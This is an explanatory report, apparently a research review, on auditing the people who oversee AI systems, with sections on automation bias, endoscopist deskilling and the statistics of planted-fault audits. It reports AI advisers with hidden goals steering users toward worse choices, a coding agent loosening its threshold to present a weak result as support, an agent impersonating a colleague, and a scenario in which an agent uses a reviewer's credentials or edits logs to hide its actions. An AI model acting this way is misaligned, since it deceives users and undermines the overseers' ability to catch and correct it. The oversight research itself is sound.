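These figures come from the results section of the 2025 preprint. Its abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral adviser in financial decisions, and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the adviser with a hidden goal. The harmful effect is large with either set of figures. Nonalgorithmic reports that, in the PNAS version, the misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight times.

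The neutral adviser provides a baseline for the table, because some people would have moved to a bad option after any long conversation about it. In financial decisions, more than a quarter did so even when the adviser was trying to help.

Users' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the adviser was harming them. In emotional decisions, the rate of harmful switches more than tripled when the adviser had a hidden goal, while the share of users who called it helpful fell by less than one percentage point. The psychological tactics made little difference to people's choices but seem to have made some of them suspicious, at least in financial decisions. Nobody asked participants directly about the adviser's motives, so more of them may have had doubts than said so.

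The decisions were hypothetical, and a person spending real money might look up whether a product exists. These advisers could also invent information, which the analysts' agent was forbidden to do. The effects in the two experiments are therefore not directly comparable. But Sabour and colleagues had a standard for judging one choice worse than another, which the analysts' experiment lacks, and their participants also followed the adviser.

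### Matched profiles

The same approach can reveal an overseer's own prejudices. An auditor prepares applications that differ only in one feature that should not matter, such as whether the applicant has a man's or a woman's name, and randomly assigns each overseer one version. If the auditor also randomises the AI's recommendation, they can distinguish prejudice from deference to the AI.

In this invented example, an overseer decides on 400 equally good job applications, 100 in each cell. The table shows how many applicants the overseer invites to an interview.

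| | AI recommends inviting | AI recommends rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name | 85% | 35% |
| Woman's name | 75% | 25% |

The AI's recommendation moves the decision by 50 points and the name moves it by 10, each with a standard error of about 4 points. The two effects combine when the AI itself discriminates. If it recommends inviting 70% of the men and 50% of the women, the overseer will invite the same percentages, a gap of 20 points. If a fair AI recommends inviting 60% of each, the overseer will invite 65% of the men and 55% of the women. Replacing the AI therefore halves the gap, and the remaining 10 points come from the overseer.

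In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany oversaw recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system, and they followed both about equally often. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender but still reflected the professionals' own prejudices. These results raise doubts about rules such as the EU AI Act that rely on human oversight to catch what technical safeguards miss.

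The professionals may have cared about discrimination and still failed to notice it. A recommendation to reject one woman may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only across many comparable applicants. Even a fair-minded overseer is unlikely to find it if they see each case once, but they would have a much better chance if they could compare the system's recommendations on matched profiles.

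### Using random leanings as an audit

An organisation could test its own overseers by randomly assigning leanings to their AI adviser. In real work, it should randomise only between options it would be content with. For anything riskier, it can use old or invented cases, so that no real applicant loses a job because of a random leaning. It can tell staff in advance that it runs such tests, without telling them when.

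A test with few decisions can show whether the agent influenced a group, but not whether it influenced a particular person. In an experiment with four choices, one in 16 people would match the agent's leaning every time even if it had not influenced them. With 20 choices, a person it had not influenced would match its leaning 10 times, give or take 2. Twenty choices are therefore enough to distinguish that person from someone who matches it 18 times, but not to rank the people in between.

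The size of the effect shows how much the adviser's position determines the overseer's decision, but not whether the overseer judges well. Someone who stubbornly ignores good advice would show an effect of zero. To find out whether people defer too much, an organisation also needs to plant recommendations with known errors.

### Recording a view first and hearing both sides

Herdagdelen and colleagues propose making decision points visible during the work. They also suggest that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the best argument for each option.

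Asking participants to record their view before the agent gives its opinion lets researchers see whether they later switch. It is less clear that this makes participants more independent. Those who had already taken a side kept it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, whereas participants overall went against the agent only 14% of the time. But people who state a view early probably hold it more firmly, so stating it may explain little of the difference. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of participants to write down their choice and their reason before hearing from the agent.

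The evidence on hearing both sides is mixed. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues described earlier, arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Presenting both sides may work better for judgment calls, which have no correct answer for the second argument to obscure. A good test would keep the coin flip, show half the participants the opposing argument as well, and see whether the 72-point effect shrinks.

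Warning people that an AI is biased seems to do little to reduce its influence. *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* (Neuroscience News) describes experiments with more than 2,500 people whose writing software suggested biased text on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Their opinions shifted towards those in the suggested text without their noticing. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the shift.

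Leaving less to discretion may be more effective. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, the effect of the label shrank when the instructions stated which quantity the agent should estimate and which variables were measured after the exposure. The farming cooperative's board, which had the authority to define productivity, could likewise have done so before anyone opened the data, so that neither the agent nor the analyst had to choose a definition.

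When a choice has to stay open, the analyst can report the results for every option. Four decisions with two options each produce 16 analyses, and an agent can run them all quickly. If 15 of the 16 show a gain above the threshold, the agent's leanings hardly matter. If only eight do, the board should know that its decision depends on how it defines success. The list of choices must include every one that matters, and an agent with a leaning may not be the best source for it.

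Someone should also compare the written conclusion with the numbers. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to look for the defensible analysis that best fitted a hypothesis. The instruction barely changed the spread of estimates but reversed one agent's conclusion about the hypothesis. In one run, that agent loosened its threshold so that it could describe a result with p = 0.10 as support. A reviewer who checked only the code and the estimates would have found little wrong.

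## Endoscopists who found fewer growths after working with AI

Professionals who rely on an AI may get worse at the same work without it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often experienced doctors in Poland found adenomas when working without AI, before and after they began using it on other days.

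### The Polish study

In late 2021 four centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. It was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared roughly three months before installation with three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

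| | Before, without AI | After, without AI | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and warning symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

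### What the detection rate measures

The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is the product of two quantities:

detection rate = share of patients with an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

If half of all patients have an adenoma, a detection rate of 28.4% means that the doctor finds an adenoma in 57% of the patients who have one. Nobody knows which patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed, so a single doctor's detection rate can't be separated into how common adenomas were among the patients and how often the doctor found them. As with the radiologists who read chest X-rays, comparing doctors' rates is fair only if their patients are similar.

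Doctors use the rate because higher rates go with fewer later bowel cancers and fewer deaths from them, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. A letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. AI may weaken the relation, since many of the extra adenomas it helps doctors find are tiny. In more encouraging results presented at a conference and reported by HMP Global Learning Network, researchers found later cancers in 0.11% of patients examined in the AI era and 0.21% of those examined before it. But other things may have improved between the two periods.

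The adenoma detection rate doesn't reflect how many adenomas a patient has or how large they are, so finding one tiny adenoma counts as much as finding five large ones. The Polish study also left out sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer and is harder to spot.

### Other explanations for the fall

The patients differed between the two periods, but the recorded differences explain little of the fall in detection. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which suggests that the share of patients in that older group fell by about 5 percentage points. That would lower the detection rate by about 1 point. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise the rate by about half a point because men have adenomas more often.

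Unrecorded changes are a bigger worry. The reason for the examination is missing in more than a third of cases. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas.

In an earlier trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. A similar gain would have taken the Polish doctors from their original 28.4% to about 34%, but they reached only 25.3% with the software. Something therefore seems to have lowered detection in examinations with AI as well as in those without it. The patients could have been different, or the doctors could have searched less carefully whether the software was on or off.

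A heavier workload could also explain the drop in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors' total workload may have risen much less, because the suspension freed them from screening examinations. Tiredness during the day is also a doubtful explanation. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* reports that unaided detection stayed steady from earlier to later procedures at a Montreal hospital.

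The result also depends heavily on a few people. Five female doctors, who did about a quarter of the unaided examinations, account for about two thirds of the overall fall. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Some of the steepest falls may be regression to the mean, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge for the centres that started highest. That can't easily explain the fall in the overall average, which was not unusually high at the start. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that American doctors now have a target of 35%. Zhou also criticises the lack of data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, because a hurried doctor would find fewer growths.

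Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) object that doctors who had lost skill should have found fewer advanced adenomas per examination, yet the number was 0.062 before and 0.063 after. However, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.03 either way, so the data are also consistent with a fall of a fifth, like the one in the main result.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose skill in three months and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when software was marking growths. Doctors could presumably drop a new habit faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

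In a reply with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of the job less because a tool does it reliably, and focus more on the others. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori answered the letters by calling their study hypothesis-generating and asking for better trials.

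### Later studies in endoscopy

A Norwegian trial later followed doctors before, during and after a period of working with AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure needs no laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

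| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group was reliably better or worse afterwards than before they used it, once the analysis adjusted for differences between the inexperienced doctors' patients.

The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio after AI was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a true value of 0.8 would fit both studies. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI, while the Polish ones still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The AI also didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

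*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, detection rates without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates continued to improve. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from working with AI.

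The letter in *Endoscopy* points out that, in the same data, doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The study did not randomise patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways that matching did not remove.

Together, these studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely for most endoscopists, but they don't rule out a smaller or temporary loss while doctors are using AI.

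### Other fields, and the argument about agents

Randomised experiments outside medicine show that people can do worse soon after they lose an AI's help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI, those who lost it solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget arithmetic, so this looks more like a loss of effort than of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, but participants chose whether to ask for help, and those who asked may have been weaker at the puzzles anyway.

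*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The engineers with the assistant had failed to learn something new, which is different from losing an old skill. A closer parallel to the endoscopists is a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, not an AI, for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

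Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this concern to people who supervise AI agents, arguing in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task stop practising it and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are less able to step in when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop, in which tired overseers approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training then produces more such plans, which get even less scrutiny.

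This position paper has no measurements of its own, so the feedback loop is a hypothesis. It draws on studies of short-term effects, such as reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, and on developers' reports that they feel distant from the code they review. The colonoscopy studies don't test the wider claim either, because those doctors still searched the bowel themselves. Someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice than those doctors did and might lose more skill. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to hand over different amounts of their work to agents, then checking every month whether they catch planted faults.

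### Following one person over time

Good results with AI can hide a decline in people's unaided performance, so an organisation that wants to notice one needs regular sessions without AI. It should choose the days for these sessions at random or by a fixed schedule, so that nobody saves easy cases for them. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend reporting performance with and without AI separately.

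Suppose a doctor does 40 colonoscopies without AI each month and normally finds adenomas in 30% of them, or 12. The hospital wants to know if the rate falls to 20%, or 8. A simple control chart plots each month's count and raises an alarm if the count falls below a limit. Chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 2.9, so a limit two standard deviations below 12 would raise an alarm at 6 or fewer.

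A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small shortfalls. Each month, the hospital takes a reference value halfway between 12 and 8, subtracts the number found, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero:

new total = old total + 10 − number found (or 0, if this is negative)

Here are eight invented months, with an alarm when the total reaches 6.

| Month | Number found | 10 − number found | Running total |
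|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 6 (alarm) |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

No single month is bad enough to set off the simple chart, but the CUSUM chart raises an alarm in month 7. The next table shows the trade-off between false alarms and delay at different limits. The averages assume that only chance and the doctor's true rate affect the count.

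| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a fall to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple chart, alarm at 3 or fewer | 140 years | 35 months |
| Simple chart, alarm at 6 or fewer | 3.5 years | 3.5 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 6 | 6.5 years | 3.5 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 8 | 19 years | 4.5 months |

With the alarm set at 6, the CUSUM chart is as fast as the second simple chart and gives about half as many false alarms. A department with 20 doctors would still get a false alarm about every four months, so an alarm should lead to a closer look, not a penalty. Smaller falls take longer to detect, about eight months for a drop from 30% to 24%, which is similar in proportion to the Polish one. If the doctor did only 10 unaided examinations a month and the hospital updated the chart after every 40, even the fall to 20% would take about 14 months to detect.

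An alarm doesn't show why the count fell. A doctor who started seeing younger patients would set it off without getting any worse at finding adenomas. At the Polish study's average rates, 40 patients aged 60 or over would produce about 14 examinations with an adenoma, and 40 younger patients about 6. The hospital should adjust the expected number for each month's patients and check whether colleagues' counts fell too. An organisation that plants faults in an AI agent's output avoids this problem if the faults stay equally hard to spot, because it knows how many there were to find.

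### Corrections

The most common proposal is scheduled practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for working doctors, either in routine work or in simulation, and Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend it for trainees in another letter. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the underlying task themselves and alternate between working with and without AI.

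The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that scheduling some work without AI is enough to prevent a decline. Its doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, far more than most schedules would require. If they did lose skill or attention, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. The Japanese doctors had AI in only half their rooms and showed no decline, but there was no group that used AI all the time, so we can't tell whether the unaided work protected them. A trial could randomly assign doctors to different amounts of unaided work.

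Unaided practice also denies patients any benefit the AI provides, and that benefit varies between hospitals. In a trial of one system at Zhou's hospital, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using it. Where AI does help, doctors could practise unaided on recordings instead.

Feedback is easier to arrange. Zhou's unit reports detection rates and inspection times to its doctors and tries to help those with low rates, but the article gives no figures for the effect. A doctor can tell from a low rate that something is wrong but not what they overlooked, so the feedback experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed suggest adding examples of the kinds of growth that doctor tends to miss.

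Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular retraining, and would give people who miss planted errors a break, a rotation or a refresher course. The right choice depends on what has gone wrong. If a doctor's detection recovers after a few weeks without AI, as Pedersen and colleagues' explanation would predict, the doctor probably needs a break from the software more than a course.

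## Designing an audit of overseers that does not use the AI as its standard

A control chart like the one for the endoscopist can show that a person is getting worse, but not whether that person was biased from the start, follows the AI too readily or misses what every colleague misses. The table compares the standards used in the ten cases.

| Case | Standard of comparison | What it detects | What it misses | Delay | Main cost |
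|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychologists | Hospital diagnoses | Wrong weighting, inconsistency | Bias in the diagnoses, rare decisive facts | Little, with old cases | Finding cases with a firm diagnosis |
| Emergency doctors | Test results and later health | Needless tests, high-risk patients left untested | Errors with no warning sign in the records | A month to a year | Linked records and a risk model |
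| Radiologists and bail judges | Colleagues with comparable cases | Differences in skill | Errors that all colleagues share | Weeks to months | Hundreds of cases per person |
| Forecasters | What happened | Overconfidence, poor resolution | Errors on questions that never resolve | Months | Writing questions with definite answers |
| Anaesthetists | Other raters, and the same rater again | Each rater's leanings and noise | Shared errors | Little | Several ratings per case |
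| Baggage screeners | Planted threats | Misses | False alarms, threats nobody planted | None | Realistic images |
| Raters of AI answers | Known errors, randomly varied style | Liking for confident or agreeable answers | Whether a matter of taste is an error | Little | Fact-checking |
| Approvers of coding agents | One planted command each | Misses by the group | False alarms, differences between individuals | None | Keeping the command from running |
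| Analysts | Randomly assigned AI leanings | Deferral | Whether deferring did harm | None | Finding options that are safe to randomise |
| Endoscopists | Their own earlier results without AI | Decline | Whether the patients or the doctors changed | Months | Work without AI |

The quick methods find only errors that somebody anticipated, so an organisation also needs slower ones, such as comparing overseers' judgements with later outcomes, to check that the quick methods test the right things.

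### An audit for a team of 20

At a hypothetical company, 20 people approve or block the actions of AI agents that manage customers' accounts. Each person reviews 2,000 actions a month, so the team reviews 40,000. The audit has six parts.

| Part | Amount per month | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bad actions | 20 per reviewer | Hit rate |
| Planted sound actions that look suspicious | 10 per reviewer | Whether a high hit rate comes from flagging too much |
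| Blind second reviews | 40 per reviewer | Differences between reviewers |
| Repeats of the reviewer's own old items | 10 per reviewer | Noise and tiredness |
| Work without the AI's risk summary | Half a day per reviewer | Dependence on the AI, loss of skill |
| Investigations of real actions | 200 flagged and 400 approved | False alarms, errors that the whole team misses |

The first four parts add 80 reviews per person, or 4% of the workload. The investigations take more time. At 20 minutes each, they take 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job.

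Some planted faults should develop over many steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some software was stored. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw one action at a time could have approved nearly all of these steps.

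In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, so a reviewer who saw the whole record might have caught the error. This figure is provisional because an AI model annotated the runs and the study included no successful runs for comparison.

The EDPS distinguishes between a second reviewer who checks the first decision and one who decides without seeing it. The audit needs the latter, because a reviewer who sees an approval may simply confirm it. First reviewers also shouldn't know which items will get a second review. Gaube and colleagues documented a hiring process with two overseers and found a risk that it would become unclear which of them was responsible for what.

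Suppose 7% of the agents' actions are bad, and reviewers catch 60% of those and wrongly flag 2% of the sound ones. If their errors are independent, two reviewers will disagree on about 56 of the 800 actions that get a second review, and an investigator can settle the disagreements. About nine bad actions will go undetected because both reviewers approved them, and more will if reviewers tend to miss the same things.

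Repeats should include many items that the reviewer flagged the first time, because people rarely change their minds about an obviously harmless action. Auditors can also measure the effect of tiredness by showing some repeats early in a shift and others late, in random order.

Each reviewer gets 5 of their 20 planted bad actions in the half-day without the AI's summary. That gives the team 100 unaided results and 300 aided ones a month, which is enough to detect a gap of about 16 percentage points between the two hit rates. The EDPS also suggests having people record their own decision before they see the system's. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the tool in 95% of cases. Decisions recorded beforehand would have shown how often the tool changed an officer's mind.

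Investigators check approved actions against what happened to the customer's account, and run blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system. The investigators should not know what the reviewer or the AI decided.

### How many planted items the audit needs

Suppose the company wants to know whether a reviewer's hit rate has fallen from 80% to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The number of planted bad actions it needs in each period is

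n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p is their average. This gives (1.27 + 0.53)² / 0.04, or about 81. If 1% of the items are planted, the reviewer has to complete 8,100 reviews in each period, which takes about four months. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 planted items per period, or more than a year of work.

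The company could plant 4% instead of 1% and get its answer in one month, but this would take more of the reviewers' time and might make them more alert than in ordinary work. Comparing a reviewer with a fixed standard of 80%, instead of with their own earlier results, would reduce the number from 81 to about 36.

To find 81 real errors instead, investigators would have to examine about 1,160 of one reviewer's actions, if 7% of actions are bad.

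The company can detect a change in the whole team sooner than in one person. With 400 planted bad actions a month, it can detect a change of about 10 percentage points in the team's hit rate from one month to the next. It should use monthly figures for the team and wait longer before judging individuals. If it then tests 20 people at the 5% level and nobody has changed, it should still expect one false positive per period.

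### Pulling individual scores towards the team average

A reviewer who catches 8 of 20 planted actions may be a poor reviewer or just have had an unlucky month. The company can allow for luck by using shrinkage, a statistical method that moves each reviewer's score towards the team average, and moves it further for reviewers who have seen fewer items.

Suppose the team's average hit rate is 60% and the reviewers' true rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The company can estimate this spread by taking the variance of the observed scores and subtracting the part that chance would produce. With these figures, a good estimate is

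estimated hit rate = (number caught + 12) / (number planted + 20)

This treats each reviewer as if they had already seen 20 extra items and caught 12 of them, which is the team average.

| Reviewer | Caught | Raw hit rate | Estimated hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 5 | 40% | 56% |
| B | 27 of 60 | 45% | 49% |
| C | 16 of 20 | 80% | 70% |
| D | 48 of 60 | 80% | 75% |

Reviewer A has the lowest raw score, but B is more likely to need help. There is about a two in three chance that A's true rate is below the team average, and about a 98% chance that B's is.

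With 20 planted items per person, shrinkage reduces the typical error in an individual score from about 11 points to 8. With 60 items, it reduces the error from about 6 points to 5. Shrinkage helps most with extreme scores, which are the ones managers tend to act on. In a typical month, the lowest of the 20 raw scores would be about 32%, while that person's true hit rate would be about 46%.

The amount of shrinkage depends on how much people's true rates differ. Airport screeners needed about 100 planted threats for a reliability of 0.7, whereas these invented reviewers would need about 47 because their true rates vary more. A company should also shrink each person's score towards the average of people who do similar work, so if the night shift handles harder actions, its members' scores should move towards the night shift's average. Shrinkage doesn't reveal a fault that the whole team misses,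 because such a fault lowers the average itself.

### Estimating how many bad actions there were

The number of actions that reviewers flag is a biased count of the bad ones, because it omits the misses and includes the false alarms. In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

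share truly bad = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

Suppose the team flags 6% of real actions, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The share of bad actions is then (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or about 6.9%, which is about 2,760 of the month's 40,000 actions. The reviewers stopped about 1,655 of those, let 1,105 through and blocked 745 sound actions.

The estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. It would be 8.5% if that rate were 1% instead of 2%, and 5.3% if the rate were 3%. A hit rate of 55% or 65% would change the estimate less, to 7.5% or 6.3%. The planted sound actions can't supply the false-alarm rate, because they look more suspicious than ordinary ones.

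The company doesn't need that rate if it investigates a random sample of flagged actions. If 138 of 200 are bad, then about 69% of the 2,400 flagged actions were bad, or about 1,656. Dividing by the 60% hit rate again gives a total of about 2,760 bad actions.

Both methods assume that planted faults are as easy to spot as real ones. If reviewers catch only 40% of real faults, rather than 60%, the formula puts the share of bad actions at 10.5% instead of 6.9%. Auditors can test this assumption by investigating a random sample of approved actions. A sample of 400 would contain about 12 bad actions if reviewers catch 60% of real faults and about 27 if they catch 40%.

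### Matching the correction to the error

The formula corrects the team's total but doesn't identify which approvals were wrong. To judge a single action, the company can weight each verdict by the reviewer's record. An average reviewer's flag multiplies the odds that an action is bad by H/F = 0.60/0.02 = 30, and an approval multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F), or about 0.41. If one reviewer flags an action and another approves it, the probability that it is bad is about 48%, provided their errors are independent. A company that lets an action run whenever the two disagree would be wrong in about half of those cases.

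A flag from someone with the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 10% is right only about 31% of the time, so the company might send that person's flags to a colleague before blocking anything. The company should base the weights on the shrunken estimates.

Weighting makes better use of the verdicts people already give. Other corrections try to improve the verdicts.

| What the audit finds | Likely problem | Correction to try first |
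|---|---|---|
| Few hits and many false alarms on one kind of action | Missing knowledge | Retrain with examples of that kind, and reassign if this fails |
| Few hits and few false alarms | Threshold too high | Explain what each error costs, and practise with frequent faults |
| More misses late in a shift | Fatigue | Rest, or fewer items per hour |
| Better results without the AI's summary | Too much deferral | Show the summary only after the reviewer has decided |
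| Different verdicts on the same item | Noise | Clearer rules, or two independent reviewers |
| Everyone misses the same fault | The task | Show more information, or block that kind of action automatically |

Reassignment helps when people have different strengths, as the child-protection investigators did. If one person is worse at everything, reassignment only moves their errors to other work, unless that work is easier or less risky.

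Low scores tend to rise after a correction even if it had no effect, because of regression to the mean. To find out whether retraining works, the company can retrain a random half of the low scorers now and the other half three months later. With so few people in each half, it may have to repeat this several times and combine the results.

### What the AI may do in the audit

A second AI model can help investigators decide where to look. Suppose it marks 2,000 of the 37,600 approved actions as suspicious. Investigators then check a random 200 of those and a random 200 of the other 35,600, and find 60 bad actions in the first sample and 3 in the second. Scaling each result up to its group gives an estimate of 600 + 534, or about 1,130 missed errors.

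The investigators found 63 bad actions in this way, instead of the 12 they could expect from a random sample of 400. However, the estimate of the total is hardly more precise, because it depends heavily on the three errors in the second group. The company could make it more precise by checking more actions from that group. The estimate also implies that nearly half of the missed errors are among the actions the model rated safe. If the company had used the model's ratings to decide which approvals were wrong, it would have counted those errors as correct approvals.

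The argument for using the AI as the standard is that AI systems are now often more accurate than human reviewers, as Anthropic's automated check was on the planted dangerous commands. That might seem to make them good enough to score the reviewers.

An AI's accuracy at identifying bad actions is a good reason to let it block actions but a poor reason to let it score people. Suppose an AI catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Reviewers P and Q each catch 60% and wrongly flag 2%, but they catch different bad actions.

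| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Share caught of the bad actions that the AI catches | 67% | 56% |
| Share caught of the bad actions that the AI misses | 0% | 100% |
| True hit rate | 60% | 60% |
| Hit rate with the AI's verdict as the standard | 58% | 49% |
| Bad actions that get past both the reviewer and the AI | 10% | 0% |

Q is much more useful than P alongside the AI, because Q and the AI together stop every bad action. But if the company scores both overseers against the AI's verdicts, P looks better, and some of Q's best decisions count as false alarms. A more accurate AI doesn't remove this problem, because the company needs a person to catch the errors the AI still makes.

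A third AI model or the investigators may share those errors, so the company needs checks that can fail for different reasons. It can compare a database before and after a command, or ask the customer what they authorised.

If the audit finds that reviewers catch almost nothing the AI misses, the company should stop counting on them as a safeguard for that task and give them better information or different work.

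### Who sets the answers and who checks the auditors

At least two people should independently agree on the right answer to each planted item before anyone uses it. If 5% of the planted "bad" actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer will score only 95% on them. Reviewers should see the reasons for an answer afterwards and be able to appeal. An appeal may show that the company's policy is ambiguous, in which case the item measures how well people guess what the author meant.

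The internal auditors also have reasons to make the team look good, and could do so by planting easy faults. An outside auditor can check this by planting two items per reviewer per month that nobody inside the company knows about. After a year, these 480 items would be enough to reveal a gap of about 7 points between the outside and inside hit rates. American airports had such a gap when a contractor repeated the covert tests that local staff normally ran. The EDPS recommends regular external audits and describes a proposal to limit auditors' terms or rotate them to keep them impartial.

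Reviewers can game the audit too. They might share planted items or flag everything that looks unusual. The company should use each item only a few times and always report the false-alarm rate beside the hit rate. Managers should not set targets that people can meet by approving quickly. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, many employees processed notices without proper review because managers rewarded volume.

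*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) considers deliberate attacks on oversight, such as stealing a reviewer's login or bribing or threatening the reviewer. An AI agent with a reviewer's credentials could act in that person's name, and one that could edit the logs could hide what it had done. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how likely these attacks are, but it still gives good reason to keep the answers and the audit logs where neither the agents nor the reviewers can change them. Ditz and colleagues also include an external advisory board that sets guidelines for oversight but has no access rights in the system.

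People who disagree with the AI need protection, or they will stop disagreeing. The EDPS describes Polish job centres where staff could formally override a tool that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A company should judge a reviewer by many decisions, and never punish them for a single block that had a sensible reason at the time. When a bad action gets through, investigators should also check whether the reviewer had enough time and the right information.

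The audit creates detailed performance records on 20 employees. In the EU, data protection law requires the company to have a lawful basis for keeping these records, to tell staff about them and to collect no more than it needs. In some countries, including Germany, works councils also have a say in technical monitoring. If the company uses an AI model to evaluate its reviewers, that model may count as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act and need human oversight.

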